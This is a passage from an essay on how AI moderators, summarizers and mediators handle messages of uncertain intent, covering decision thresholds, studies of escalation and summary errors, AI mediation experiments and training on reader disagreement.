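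The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its decisions, has dealt with several such misreadings. In a 2021 case, a Facebook user had adapted a popular cartoon of a sweating figure who can't choose between two buttons, replacing the figure's face with a Turkish flag. One button was labeled with a denial of the Armenian genocide, and the other with the claim that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. One of Facebook's moderators thought the post was hate speech, and another thought it broke a rule against cruelty to victims. The Board ordered Facebook to restore it. Most members thought it mocked the Turkish government for holding both positions at once, but a minority didn't think the user's purpose was clear enough.

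In another case that year, a North American Indigenous artist posted a picture of a beaded belt made in response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school in Canada. Its title quoted "Kill the Indian", an old slogan for forcing Indigenous children to give up their culture. Meta's automated system flagged the post as possible hate speech, a human reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Board chose the case. In the statistics, the failed appeal would have counted as evidence that the removal was right.

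Those reviewers were people, so doing better than humans is a low standard for posts like these. The Board recommended that Meta measure how accurately it applies the exceptions in its hate speech rules, including those for art and for posts that condemn abuses or use a slur in an empowering way. Those error rates would address the employees' complaint much more directly than the 13% figure does.

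## When should a moderator act, ask or pass the case to a person?

Suppose Ana and Ben's employer bans deliberate put-downs in its team chats, and an automated moderator has to decide whether to give Ben a formal warning. Ben denies that he meant a put-down, but most guilty speakers at this company would do the same, so the moderator still puts the chance that he meant one at 46%. The moderator can't decide from that number alone, because warning an innocent employee and ignoring a real put-down may not be equally bad.

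### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability of abuse, W the cost of a wrongful sanction and M the cost of missing real abuse. Over many similar cases, sanctioning costs (1 − p) × W on average, and doing nothing costs p × M. A sanction is the cheaper choice when

p > W / (W + M).

If the employer thinks a wrongful warning is four times as bad as a missed put-down, W is 4 and M is 1, so the moderator should warn people only when p is above 0.8.

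The moderator could also ask Ben or pass the case to a reviewer. Suppose the time and annoyance of doing either count as a loss of 0.35, and assume for now that either one always reveals the truth.

| Probability that Ben meant a dig | Leave it | Warn him | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.80 | 0.35 | Leave it |
| 0.46 | 0.46 | 2.16 | 0.35 | Ask |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Ask |
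| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Warn him |

If the estimated probability that the speaker is guilty is 0.46, asking is the best choice. If it is 0.30, the estimate for a company where fewer guilty speakers would deny it, the moderator should leave the message alone. Asking is the best choice from 0.35 to about 0.91, so a warning requires a higher probability than it would if the moderator couldn't ask.

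How bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation is a value judgment, and a platform implicitly changes that judgment when it changes its threshold. Lowering a threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, means deciding that a wrongful removal is no worse than a missed violation. Early in the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing posts from the region. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), this reduced the risk of missing violations but also removed a lot of content that broke no rules.

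### When the answer is another denial

In practice, Ben may just deny it again. Asking him is worthwhile only if some answer would change what the moderator does.

Suppose the moderator starts with a 0.5 probability that the speaker meant a dig. If 80% of guilty speakers and 95% of innocent ones would deny it when asked, a denial lowers the estimate to 0.46 and anything else raises it to 0.80, which just reaches the threshold for a warning. Either way, the moderator can do no better than leave the message alone, so asking is worth nothing. If only 40% of guilty speakers would deny it, a failure to deny raises the estimate to 0.92, which is enough for a warning. Asking then reduces the expected loss from mistakes from 0.50 to 0.30. That reduction of 0.20 justifies a quick automated message with a burden of 0.05, but not a question that takes up someone's time at a burden of 0.35.

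Asking helps more when the moderator is about to punish someone. Suppose it estimates a 0.85 probability that Ben is guilty, and 60% of innocent speakers but only 15% of guilty ones could produce emails like the supplier's. If Ben produces them, the estimate drops to 0.59 and the moderator doesn't warn him. If he can't, it rises to 0.92. Asking reduces the expected loss from mistakes from 0.60 to 0.37.

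Meta already asks users a version of this question, but only after it has removed a post. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. The Oversight Board reports that eight in ten of these users used a new option to add context, and that one in three of those chose "it was a joke", which amounts to nearly two million claims of joking in a month. A user who wasn't joking can choose this option as easily as one who was, so Meta would learn more by asking for something it can check, such as what the joke referred to.

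Reviewers make mistakes too. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), which compares ways of dividing decisions between people and machines, includes those mistakes in the expected loss from deferring to a person. Suppose a reviewer recognizes 80% of real digs and wrongly condemns 10% of innocent messages. If the probability that Ben's message is a dig is 0.46, the reviewer's errors add an expected loss of about 0.31. Adding 0.35 for the review itself brings the total to 0.66, compared with 0.46 for leaving the message alone.

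### Why the most disputed posts may not be the ones to escalate

Many systems escalate the posts their model is least sure about. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether this finds the posts people disagree about and whether it saves money.

The commercial model cost $0.000025 per comment and returned probabilities instead of text. It answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. One question was whether the comment was toxic, six covered narrower categories such as threats and insults, and three covered sarcasm, coded language and personal targets.

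Yadav took two measures of doubt from the model's answers. The first was its confidence about toxicity, measured by how close its answer was to 50%. The second was how undecided it was, on average, about the six narrower categories. Yadav then tested how well each measure identified the quarter of comments that divided raters most. The first had an AUC of 0.46, no better than guessing, and the second had an AUC of 0.75.

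The ranking changed when the aim was to reduce the penalty for errors and reviews. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for missed abuse, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review, then averaged it over every possible share of comments sent to reviewers. Escalating the comments the model was least confident about gave an average penalty of 0.504. Using the measure that was good at finding disagreement gave 0.542, about the same as choosing at random (0.546). Perfect choices would have given 0.417.

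Both results can be true because mistakes about comments that divide people don't always do much harm. With Yadav's error weights, the threshold for removal is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17. The table uses the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is abusive, as Yadav did.

| Share who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
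| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | Nothing |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | Nothing |

A review reduces expected loss most when about one rater in six objects to a comment. Raters disagree most when half of them object, but the platform can then remove the comment with an expected loss no higher than that of a review.

The model's confidence picked out comments fairly close to the 17% threshold by luck, because the model overestimated toxicity. When it gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, only about 24% of raters agreed. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest to 50% gave an average loss of 0.554, worse than choosing at random. Escalating those nearest to the threshold brought it back to 0.504. A platform should therefore correct its model's probabilities first, then escalate the posts for which even the better automatic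 action has a high expected loss.

This luck probably wouldn't help Ben's employer. With costs of 4 and 1, reviews reduce the expected cost most at probabilities near 0.8, far from where this model is least sure. Yadav tried 15 combinations of costs, all of which treated missed abuse as at least twice as bad as a wrongful removal. In a sample of ordinary comments, when the model was 97% sure a comment was toxic, raters called it toxic only 49% of the time on average, so even that score wouldn't justify a warning from the employer.

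The two kinds of doubt aren't always separate, either. Classifiers built to detect toxicity were noticeably less confident about comments that divided raters. On hate speech from another platform, the measure based on narrower categories no longer detected disagreement (0.52). The three questions closest to intent, about sarcasm, coded language and targets, had been just as unhelpful on the original comments.

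### Agents that give similar reasons and disagree

Another way to find contested posts is to have several models argue about them. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), five copies of the small model GPT-5.4-Nano each judged the posts from a different standpoint: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy voted to keep or remove the post and wrote its reasons.

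Wawer and Chudziak counted the agents as agreeing if at least four voted the same way. To compare the agents' reasons, they converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the similarity over all ten pairs of agents. They counted the reasons as similar if the average was at least 0.72.

The method was tested on 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. This made it possible to calculate how much the ratings of each post varied.

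| Agents' votes | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about posts for which the agents gave similar reasons but voted differently. Wawer and Chudziak suspect that such posts involve a conflict of values, because the agents identify the same things but weigh them differently.

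The combination of votes and reasons identified the quarter of posts that people disagreed about most with an AUC of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.59. Five simpler measures had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.68 and F1s of 0.47 to 0.51. These were the difference in reasons alone, the split in votes alone, one agent's stated confidence, and two measures of how much a single agent's answers varied over ten attempts. A classifier trained on 200 posts with human ratings did about as well as the combination, with an AUC of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.56. The agents' different standpoints mattered, because five agents with identical instructions did no better than comparing reasons alone.

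Wawer and Chudziak consider posts safest to automate when the agents agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed more about those posts than about the ones where the agents agreed for different reasons. The first group had only 41 posts, so this difference may be due to chance. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 posts. If a platform sent all of those to human reviewers, at least two-thirds of the reviews would go to posts outside the most disputed quarter of the 1,000.

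The method also doesn't show why people disagree. The writer of one post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying "everything we built". Agents focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. They may have disagreed about values, but nobody knew who "these people" were. If the answer is in the rest of the thread, a moderator should look there before asking a panel to weigh free speech against harm.

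### Predicting the moderator's own mistakes

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simple model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong. The second model used the probabilities behind the decision, the language model's stated confidence, and two warning flags, one for missing evidence and one for cases the policy didn't clearly cover.

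On 1,680 English texts, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, this raised the AUC for telling right decisions from wrong ones from 0.84 for the best simple measure to 0.93. On 1,500 videos in 12 languages, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The reported savings look much too large. The cost formula adds the cost of every error the system misses but also subtracts the cost of every error it catches, so each catch counts twice. The published scores for GPT-4o-mini imply that the system escalated about 105 wrong decisions and 43 correct ones, and missed 45 errors. Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. With the cost of one error as the unit, the total is 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140, compared with 150 for never escalating. That is a saving of 7%, while the published dollar figures imply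 70%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 153, slightly worse than never escalating. The second model still chooses what to escalate better than the simpler measures, which escalated far more correct decisions. But at that review cost, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong.

The two flags may be more useful than the savings. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and rewriting the guidelines when policies are unclear. The second suggestion is sensible. But in Ben's case, a senior reviewer who sees only the chat has no more information about the supplier than the model, so the flag for missing evidence should lead someone to ask.

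### What reviewers can add, and how much they can take

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven belonged to a case in which two moderators, human or automated, had made opposite decisions. Trolling, where the user's intent is often unclear, made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the others.

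Language models were least useful where human moderators disagreed and needed help. The best of six, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.61 on cases the moderators had decided without dispute and 0.51 on cases they had disagreed about. The lower score is about what guessing would achieve on this balanced sample.

Human moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served, on average, 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners, and recommend sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to senior ones. But they treated the last decision in each case as the right one, so the same pattern would appear if senior moderators made the final decision whether or not they were right.

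Reviewers of any rank can look for the supplier's emails and ask questions that an automated moderator can't. They also have the authority to decide what the company will do when nobody can establish the truth. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that when intent is ambiguous, the model should give human experts reasons and leave the decision to them. The model would need to give reasons for both readings, or the reviewer might just adopt the model's reading.

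Platforms can escalate only a tiny share of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer handled 10,000 posts a month, together they could check one post in 400. Companies have been reducing these teams since, and TikTok is now doing so too, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

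Lykouris and Weng show that a fixed rule, such as escalating everything between 0.35 and 0.91, wastes this limited time. On a busy day, the queue grows and harmful posts keep spreading while they wait. On a quiet day, reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes they could have prevented. Their alternative compares the harm a review is expected to prevent with the delay it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In Ben's case, the threshold for escalating might be 0.35 on a quiet morning and 0.60 after a product launch. At 0.46, the moderator would escalate his message in the morning but leave it alone after the launch.

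The model assumes that reviewers always recognize harm correctly, which makes reviews look more valuable than they are. It is still useful for showing that a post near the threshold isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. If two messages each have a 46% chance of being digs, the reviewer should take the one with a long thread to read before the one with no other context.

### Actions that need no finding of intent

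A moderator can sometimes reduce the harm without deciding what anyone meant. Before Ben posts his message, it could tell him that some readers may think he is blaming Ana for the delay and ask whether he wants to change it.

Even a weak prompt can be worthwhile because it causes so little annoyance. Suppose the annoyance counts as a loss of 0.05 and the prompt persuades half of the people who meant a dig to drop it. If the probability of a dig is 0.46, the expected loss is 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.28, less than the loss from leaving the message alone or from asking (0.35). If the probability is 0.30, the expected loss is 0.20, again the lowest of the options.

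Meta introduced similar alerts after the Oversight Board overturned the company's removal of a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The commenter was a supporter of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered an alert before publication, 17 million of them under the rules on bullying and harassment. These are counts of alerts, so they don't show how many people softened their posts. Someone who does mean an insult could also learn from an alert how to make it easier to deny.

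Platforms can also put a warning screen over a post or show it to fewer people, which is milder than removal but still has drawbacks. Meta restored a video of hostages taken from Israel, adding a warning screen but keeping the video out of recommendations. The Oversight Board doubted that reducing the reach of posts like this, which draw attention to human rights abuses, was justified, and criticized platforms for doing so without explanation. Users can't explain what a post meant if they don't know the platform has hidden it.

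### Should rules ignore intent altogether?

Moderators wouldn't have to estimate intentions if rules dealt only with a message's effects. Ben's message embarrasses Ana in front of the team whatever he meant by it. Nobody can check his intention directly, and a rule that depends on intention rewards people who are good at deniable insults.

This objection is clearly right for some content. The Oversight Board wants rules on sexual deepfakes to focus on whether the person shown consented. Someone who posts one as a joke still harms that person.

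The effect of words often depends on the purpose that readers see in them. For example, a rule that ignored purpose would have removed the cartoon with the Turkish flag, which the Board ordered Facebook to restore. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* explains that most of the Board's members thought the cartoon fell under an exception for posts that condemn hatred or raise awareness of it.

A defender of effects-only rules can reply that the moderator should consider how the whole post would strike a reasonable reader, who would recognize the satire. This reply works whenever the post or its context shows the purpose. Uncertainty remains, because the moderator must estimate the chance that a reasonable reader would find the post demeaning, and still needs a threshold. The moderator also has to judge by a reasonable reader's response rather than the number of complaints, or a few hostile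 users could get anyone's posts removed.

Ignoring intent is harder to defend when the platform punishes a person. Someone who set out to humiliate a colleague is more likely to do it again than someone who forgot to mention a supplier, so even an employer who cares only about future harm has a reason to treat them differently. It is also unfair to put a mark on Ben's record for a misunderstanding he couldn't have foreseen.

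The employer could therefore judge the message by its effect and Ben by his intent. If the employer considers hiding a harmless message exactly as bad as leaving up a demeaning one, the moderator should hide a message when the chance that it is demeaning is above 50%. If there is a 60% chance that a reasonable reader would see a dig, the moderator should hide the message until Ben rewords it. It shouldn't warn him if there is only a 46% chance that he meant one.

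## How should a summary or a mediator present a disputed phrase?

Even if the moderator takes no action, a summary of the thread can get Ben into trouble. Suppose Ana has objected in the chat, Ben has answered her, and a manager who missed the exchange asks an AI system what happened. The system could write, "Ben criticized Ana for sending the document late," or it could write, "Ben wrote 'Great, thanks for finally sending this.' Ana took it as criticism, and Ben says he was relieved that the supplier's delay was over."

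The first version settles the dispute by stating that Ben meant to criticize someone, that his target was Ana, and that she was late. The second contains only what the manager could confirm by scrolling up. It is also three times as long, so a system can't treat every remark this way, but the extra length is justified when people in the thread disagree about a remark or when the reader may act on it.

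### Verbs that take sides

Naming who holds each view isn't enough if the verb takes a side.

| Wording | What the manager will gather |
|---|---|
| "Ana pointed out that Ben was criticizing her" | He was criticizing her |
| "Ana got upset about Ben's message" | The problem may be Ana's mood |
| "Ben clarified that he meant the supplier" | His explanation is true |
| "Ben claimed that he meant the supplier" | He may be lying |
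| "Ben said that he meant the supplier" | He said so |

Quoting Ben exactly avoids choosing a verb for his message, but it can still mislead. If nobody in the thread objected, quoting him word for word will make the manager wonder why and imply that something was wrong with the message. In that case, "Ana posted the document and Ben thanked her" is usually better, even though "thanked" leaves out a possible dig. A system that shares summaries with a team should also leave out anything Ana said only to her private adviser.

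### What model summaries get wrong

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had annotators check summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, written by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. In 20.8% of the summaries, the model presented a speaker's claim as fact. This tended to happen near the start, where people had explained why they wanted help and the model repeated the explanation as though it had been verified.

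The annotators also marked summaries as wrong for adding a reason for what someone said. In a constructed example, the summary adds that a person asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry." The word "probably" doesn't excuse the addition, because nobody in the conversation mentioned hunger. "Ben thanked Ana, probably through gritted teeth" would be the same kind of error.

A second model may not catch these problems. Ramnath and colleagues asked four models to find each type of error and scored them on a scale where guessing would get 50%. GPT-5 scored 78% at spotting speakers' statements presented as facts, but the other three scored only 52% to 57%. On changes of meaning, such as exaggerating a remark or turning a question into a statement, all four scored between 48% and 55%. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept bigger changes in meaning than the annotators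 did. If so, a checking model could easily accept "criticized" as a description of Ben's thank-you.

The study is only indirect evidence about disputed phrases, because its conversations weren't quarrels and its annotators didn't count dropped hedges separately. *How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence. It examines summaries of how people treat each other in a conversation, using threads from a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their views.

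In one thread, Speaker2 answers a question about capitalism at length. Speaker4 replies that this "addressed ZERO of my question." Speaker2 writes, "Thanks for the attitude," and Speaker4 denies having an attitude. GPT-3.5 left the quarrel out of an ordinary summary. In a summary written by people, Speaker4 "rudely invalidates" the answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to describe the interaction, it wrote that Speaker2 was "perceiving Speaker4's questions as confrontational", which leaves open whether Speaker4 meant to be confrontational.

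The rest of the thread supports the model's cautious wording. Speaker2 wonders whether they read too much into "ZERO" and apologizes. Speaker4 explains that they type the way they talk, and that people often accuse them of being rude. The model's summary omits both the apology and the explanation, which the human summary includes. A good summary would combine the model's wording with the human summary's ending. "Rudely" may still fairly describe how a reasonable reader would take the reply, but the thread doesn't show that Speaker4 meant to be rude.

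The human writers had a reason to label the tone. One had read the thread, and the other, who hadn't, asked questions such as whether a comment was overtly rude or merely blunt. In a comparison of 20 human summaries with 20 of the model's, all the human summaries mentioned tone, but only 75% of the model's did. So this example doesn't show that models are generally more careful than people about intent.

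Hua and colleagues also tested how summaries affect readers. Twenty students guessed whether conversations would end in a comment that moderators removed, as half of the conversations did. Students who read the full transcripts were right 60% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5. With human summaries, they were right 62% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.0. With the model's summaries, the figures were 59% and 3.6. The human summaries made readers more confident without making them noticeably more accurate, but the summaries differed in more than their tone labels, so we can't be certain what caused this. Busy managers are likely to rely on summaries despite this problem, because reading one took 31 seconds, compared with 132 for a transcript.

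### Putting doubt into words

A system could write, "Ben may have been criticizing Ana." This is true whether the chance is 5% or 60%, so the manager has to guess the system's estimate.

A number is clearer, but it can look more exact than it is. The earlier estimate that Ben meant a dig fell from 46% to 30% when we changed only the assumption about how often speakers who meant a dig deny it. A system that doesn't know which assumption is right shouldn't report 46%. It could write "somewhere between 30% and 50%", or "possibly, but I'd lean slightly towards relief". Either wording should make clear that the estimate is about Ben's intention, not how the message came across.

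The system should name the alternative interpretation, because hedges don't help if they all support the same one, as the chatbots' did. "This was either a dig at Ana or relief about the supplier" contains no hedges, but the manager learns what is in doubt and could find out more by asking about the supplier.

Developers can test a summary's wording by asking readers what they took from it. Suppose a system puts the chance that a phrase was meant as a dig at 40%, but managers who read its summary put it at 75% on average. The system's estimate may be well calibrated, but its summary is making managers overconfident.

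### Experiments with AI mediators

A mediator can ask people what they meant, which a summarizer usually can't. So far, though, researchers have mostly tested whether AI mediators calm people down and help them reach agreements.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people played a seller arguing with a buyer about a basketball jersey. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator with no special training joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. For the AI mediator, a small version of GPT-5 decided when to step in and the full model wrote the messages.

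GPT-4.1 scored the emotions in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It didn't fall significantly with human mediators, or without a mediator at the points where the AI would have stepped in. However, the scores are not very reliable, because the measure combined anger, fear and sadness, and only GPT-4.1's anger scores correlated even moderately with people's ratings (0.58). The correlations for fear (0.03) and sadness (0.10) were close to zero.

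The effect on agreements was less certain. Hale and Gratch expected a good mediator to help most when the two sides cared about different things, because each could then give up something it didn't mind losing. The AI's advantage over human mediators seemed to grow in such disputes, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Sellers walked away or were left without a deal in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human and 54% with none. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

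Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had 12 models judge 737 hostile Reddit threads for unfair claims and emotional triggers, then write messages to calm the users. Another model graded the results, and the averages ranged only from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10. The researchers also had a model play the users, and reported that mediation made the simulated users' replies less toxic but hardly less argumentative. The models' messages were longer and harder to read than human mediators' messages from an earlier dataset, and they asked fewer questions.

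Judging a message before responding to it is risky when its meaning is unclear. If the first step labels Ben's message an unfair attack, the second may produce a reply such as "Ben, I understand your frustration with Ana." That sounds kind, but it tells the whole team that Ben was frustrated with her.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, tested whether models can identify when a mediator should step in. They used GPT-4o-mini to write conversations between people from different countries, with a conflict starting at a chosen turn. In one, a man from Cyprus and a woman from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbor. Six models had to pick the exact turn for the mediator to speak. They were right 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six possible turns. Five of the six models picked too early a turn in at least 64% of conversations.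 All six are old models. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of three small models to between 92% and 98%, but only on conversations generated in the same way.

None of these experiments measured whether the mediator understood what anyone had meant. A mediator could calm Ana by convincing her that Ben was only relieved, and her emotion score would improve equally whether or not this was true.

### Borrowing from conversational repair

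People correct misreadings in conversation all the time, often by saying something like "No, I don't mean that, I mean this." Researchers call this repair. Schegloff studied a phone call between two sisters who had failed to meet up. One says she'll probably see the other "one of these days", and her sister takes this as a complaint and starts making excuses. The first sister replies that she isn't asking her to come down.

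The correction was possible only because the excuses revealed the misreading. If Ana goes to her manager without saying anything to Ben, Ben never gets the chance to correct a misreading. A mediator can give him that chance by telling him, with Ana's permission, how she took his message.

This is also why stepping in too early can do harm. If the mediator speaks before Ana has reacted, it has to guess how she read the phrase, and may suggest an insult she hadn't noticed. A private prompt to Ben before he posts avoids this because Ana never sees it.

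The mediator doesn't need to know why the two readings came apart. Schegloff found that people correct misreadings in much the same way whatever caused them. For Ben and Ana, the mediator could ask these questions in order:

1. Ask Ben, "What did you have in mind when you wrote 'finally'?" This is better than "Did you mean the supplier?", which would hand him an excuse.
2. Ask Ana, "What did you take Ben to be saying, and which words gave you that impression?" She may object to the blame, the tone or the fact that he wrote it in front of everyone.
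3. Tell Ben, "Ana took 'finally' to mean that she was late," and ask whether he meant that.
4. Tell Ana what Ben answered, and ask whether it explains the message. She may not have known about the supplier, or may know something that doesn't fit his story.
5. Ask both of them what they would like the rest of the team to know.

It is best to ask Ana and Ben the first four questions separately, because Ana may accept a poor explanation if Ben is listening, and Ben may admit more in private.

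The last question can solve a practical problem even if the others fail. Ben could post, "To be clear, the delay was the supplier's and not Ana's," which would repair most of the damage to her reputation whatever he originally meant. The AI mediators in the jersey experiment seem suited to this kind of step, since they suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

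But a speaker can also use repair to back out of a remark they meant seriously. So if Ana accepts Ben's explanation, a summary should report that she accepted it, not that he meant relief.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It says deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone violate honesty norms, and calls them "epistemic cowardice". It also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives "where relevant" and not to mislead people through selective emphasis or implication, even if every statement is true.

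These rules exclude several answers about Ben. "He was having a dig at you" is too confident. "Only Ben can know" is true, but saying it is cowardly if Claude has a view and withholds it to avoid upsetting Ana. A summary that quotes Ben and reports Ana's complaint but omits his explanation would break the rule on selective emphasis.

Anthropic allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from the context, such as explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. This exception should not cover Ana's message, "Ben humiliated me, how should I reply?", because she may not have noticed that she is assuming anything, whereas someone who asks about tarot knows that other people doubt it. Claude should therefore mention the assumption before it helps her write a reply.

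OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced an updated version of the company's rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists the rules' titles, including "Express uncertainty", "Don't be sycophantic" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". All three suit Ana's case. For example, an adviser could tell her that its answer assumes nobody else held up the document. Another rule, "Assume an objective point of view", is harder to apply. It could mean giving Ana's and Ben's accounts equal space, or giving more weight to the one with better evidence.

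Models don't always meet the aims set out in published rules. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". In the both-sides test, a recent Claude model still cleared both people of blame in many of the quarrels.

### Does neutrality protect people who insinuate?

A critic could say that all this care helps people who are good at deniable insults. If Ben is one of them and every summary reads "Ana took it as criticism, and Ben says he meant relief", his innocent explanation is always recorded, and Ana gradually comes to look like someone who takes offense easily. The format also reads the same whether he almost certainly meant an insult or almost certainly didn't.

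The problem gets worse when a system summarizes each thread separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colleague who habitually needles Ana would use barbed wording in 30% of his replies to her, and an innocent colleague would do so in 10%. Four barbed replies among Ben's last ten would then be about 18 times as likely if he has the habit as if he doesn't. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that he has it should now see a 67% chance. Ten neutral summaries would not show this, because each would describe its message as an isolated misunderstanding. The pattern could still have an innocent explanation, such as Ana handling all the work that depends on the slow supplier.

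The critic is right about permanent neutrality. Reporting both accounts is a sensible starting point when the evidence is weak, but a system should say which account is better supported when it can. Suppose the records available to the system also include one of these:

- Just before posting, Ben wrote to a friend, "Watch me thank Ana for finally doing her job." The summary should state that he was criticizing her, and add that he denies it.
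- The supplier had delivered three weeks earlier, and Ben knew. The summary should point out that his explanation doesn't fit the dates. This makes a dig more likely but doesn't prove it, since he may have had another reason to be relieved.
- An hour earlier, Ben had told the team, "The supplier's files are in, so Ana can finally finish." The system should tell Ana that he was very probably relieved, even if she would rather hear that she was right.

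Someone who insinuates carefully will leave no evidence of their intention, and better wording in a summary can't make up for that. But a summary can report the effect of a message even when the intention is unclear. "Three people on the team took this as criticism of Ana, and Ben had not mentioned the supplier to them" is fair to Ben without treating Ana's complaint as a private feeling. It also gives the manager a good reason to ask Ben to be clearer next time.

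### Three replies to Ana

Suppose Ana pastes Ben's message into a private adviser, explains that he posted it in front of the whole team, and asks whether it was a dig. She doesn't mention the supplier. An overconfident adviser might reply:

> Yes, that was a dig. "Finally" is a passive-aggressive way of telling you, and everyone else, that you were late. I'd tell him you won't be spoken to like that.

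The adviser has one sentence from Ben and doesn't know what caused the delay. Its advice depends entirely on its guess about what he meant. If Ben was relieved, Ana will start an argument over an insult he didn't intend.

An empty reply avoids that mistake but doesn't help her:

> Tone is hard to judge in writing, and people can read the same message differently. Only Ben knows what he meant. You could talk to him about it, or let it go if that feels right.

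All of this is true, but the adviser could have written it without reading the message. It would fit just as well if Ben had called Ana lazy and useless. A developer can look for empty replies by swapping in a very different message and checking whether the reply still makes sense.

A calibrated reply uses what the message does show:

> It might have been a dig, but I can't tell from this message alone. "Finally" suggests that the wait felt long to Ben, but not that he blames you for it. He could have been annoyed with you, or just glad to have the document, especially if something else held it up. I can see why it stung in front of the team, and some of them may have taken it the way you did. Did anyone else contribute to the delay, and does he write like this to other people? If you'd rather ask him, you could say, "When you wrote 'finally', did you mean that I was late?"

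This adviser doesn't give a percentage because it has no information about how often Ben takes digs at people. It keeps his intention separate from the effect on the team, and Ana's reply to either of its questions could change its answer. If she replies that the supplier's files arrived only that morning, it should tell her that Ben was more likely expressing relief. If she replies that nothing held her up and that Ben writes "finally" only to her, it should tell her that he probably meant it as a dig.

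## How can a model be trained to represent uncertainty about meaning?

A developer can ask for replies like the last one in a prompt, but instructions don't always work as intended. For example, GPT-4.1 began to side against users when it was told not to flatter them. Training changes the model itself, and researchers have tried five training methods that could apply to messages whose meaning is disputed.

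| Method | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader distributions | A message and its thread | The share of readers who chose each label | A probability for each label |
| Annotator models | A message and a particular reader's identity or past labels | That reader's label | A prediction for each reader, which the system can add up |
| Adjustment after training | A finished model's probabilities | Labels for a sample of messages | Corrected probabilities |
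| Rewards for several interpretations | A question and its context | Every answer that annotators accepted | A list of interpretations with an answer for each |
| Calibration rewards | A question | Whether the model's answer was right | An answer and a stated confidence |

### Training on reader distributions

Suppose six of ten readers see a dig in Ben's message. Ordinary training uses the label "dig" and penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gives to "dig". The penalty keeps falling as p approaches 1, so the model learns to be certain. Training on the reader distribution uses all ten votes:

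penalty = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At p = 0.95 it is 1.23.

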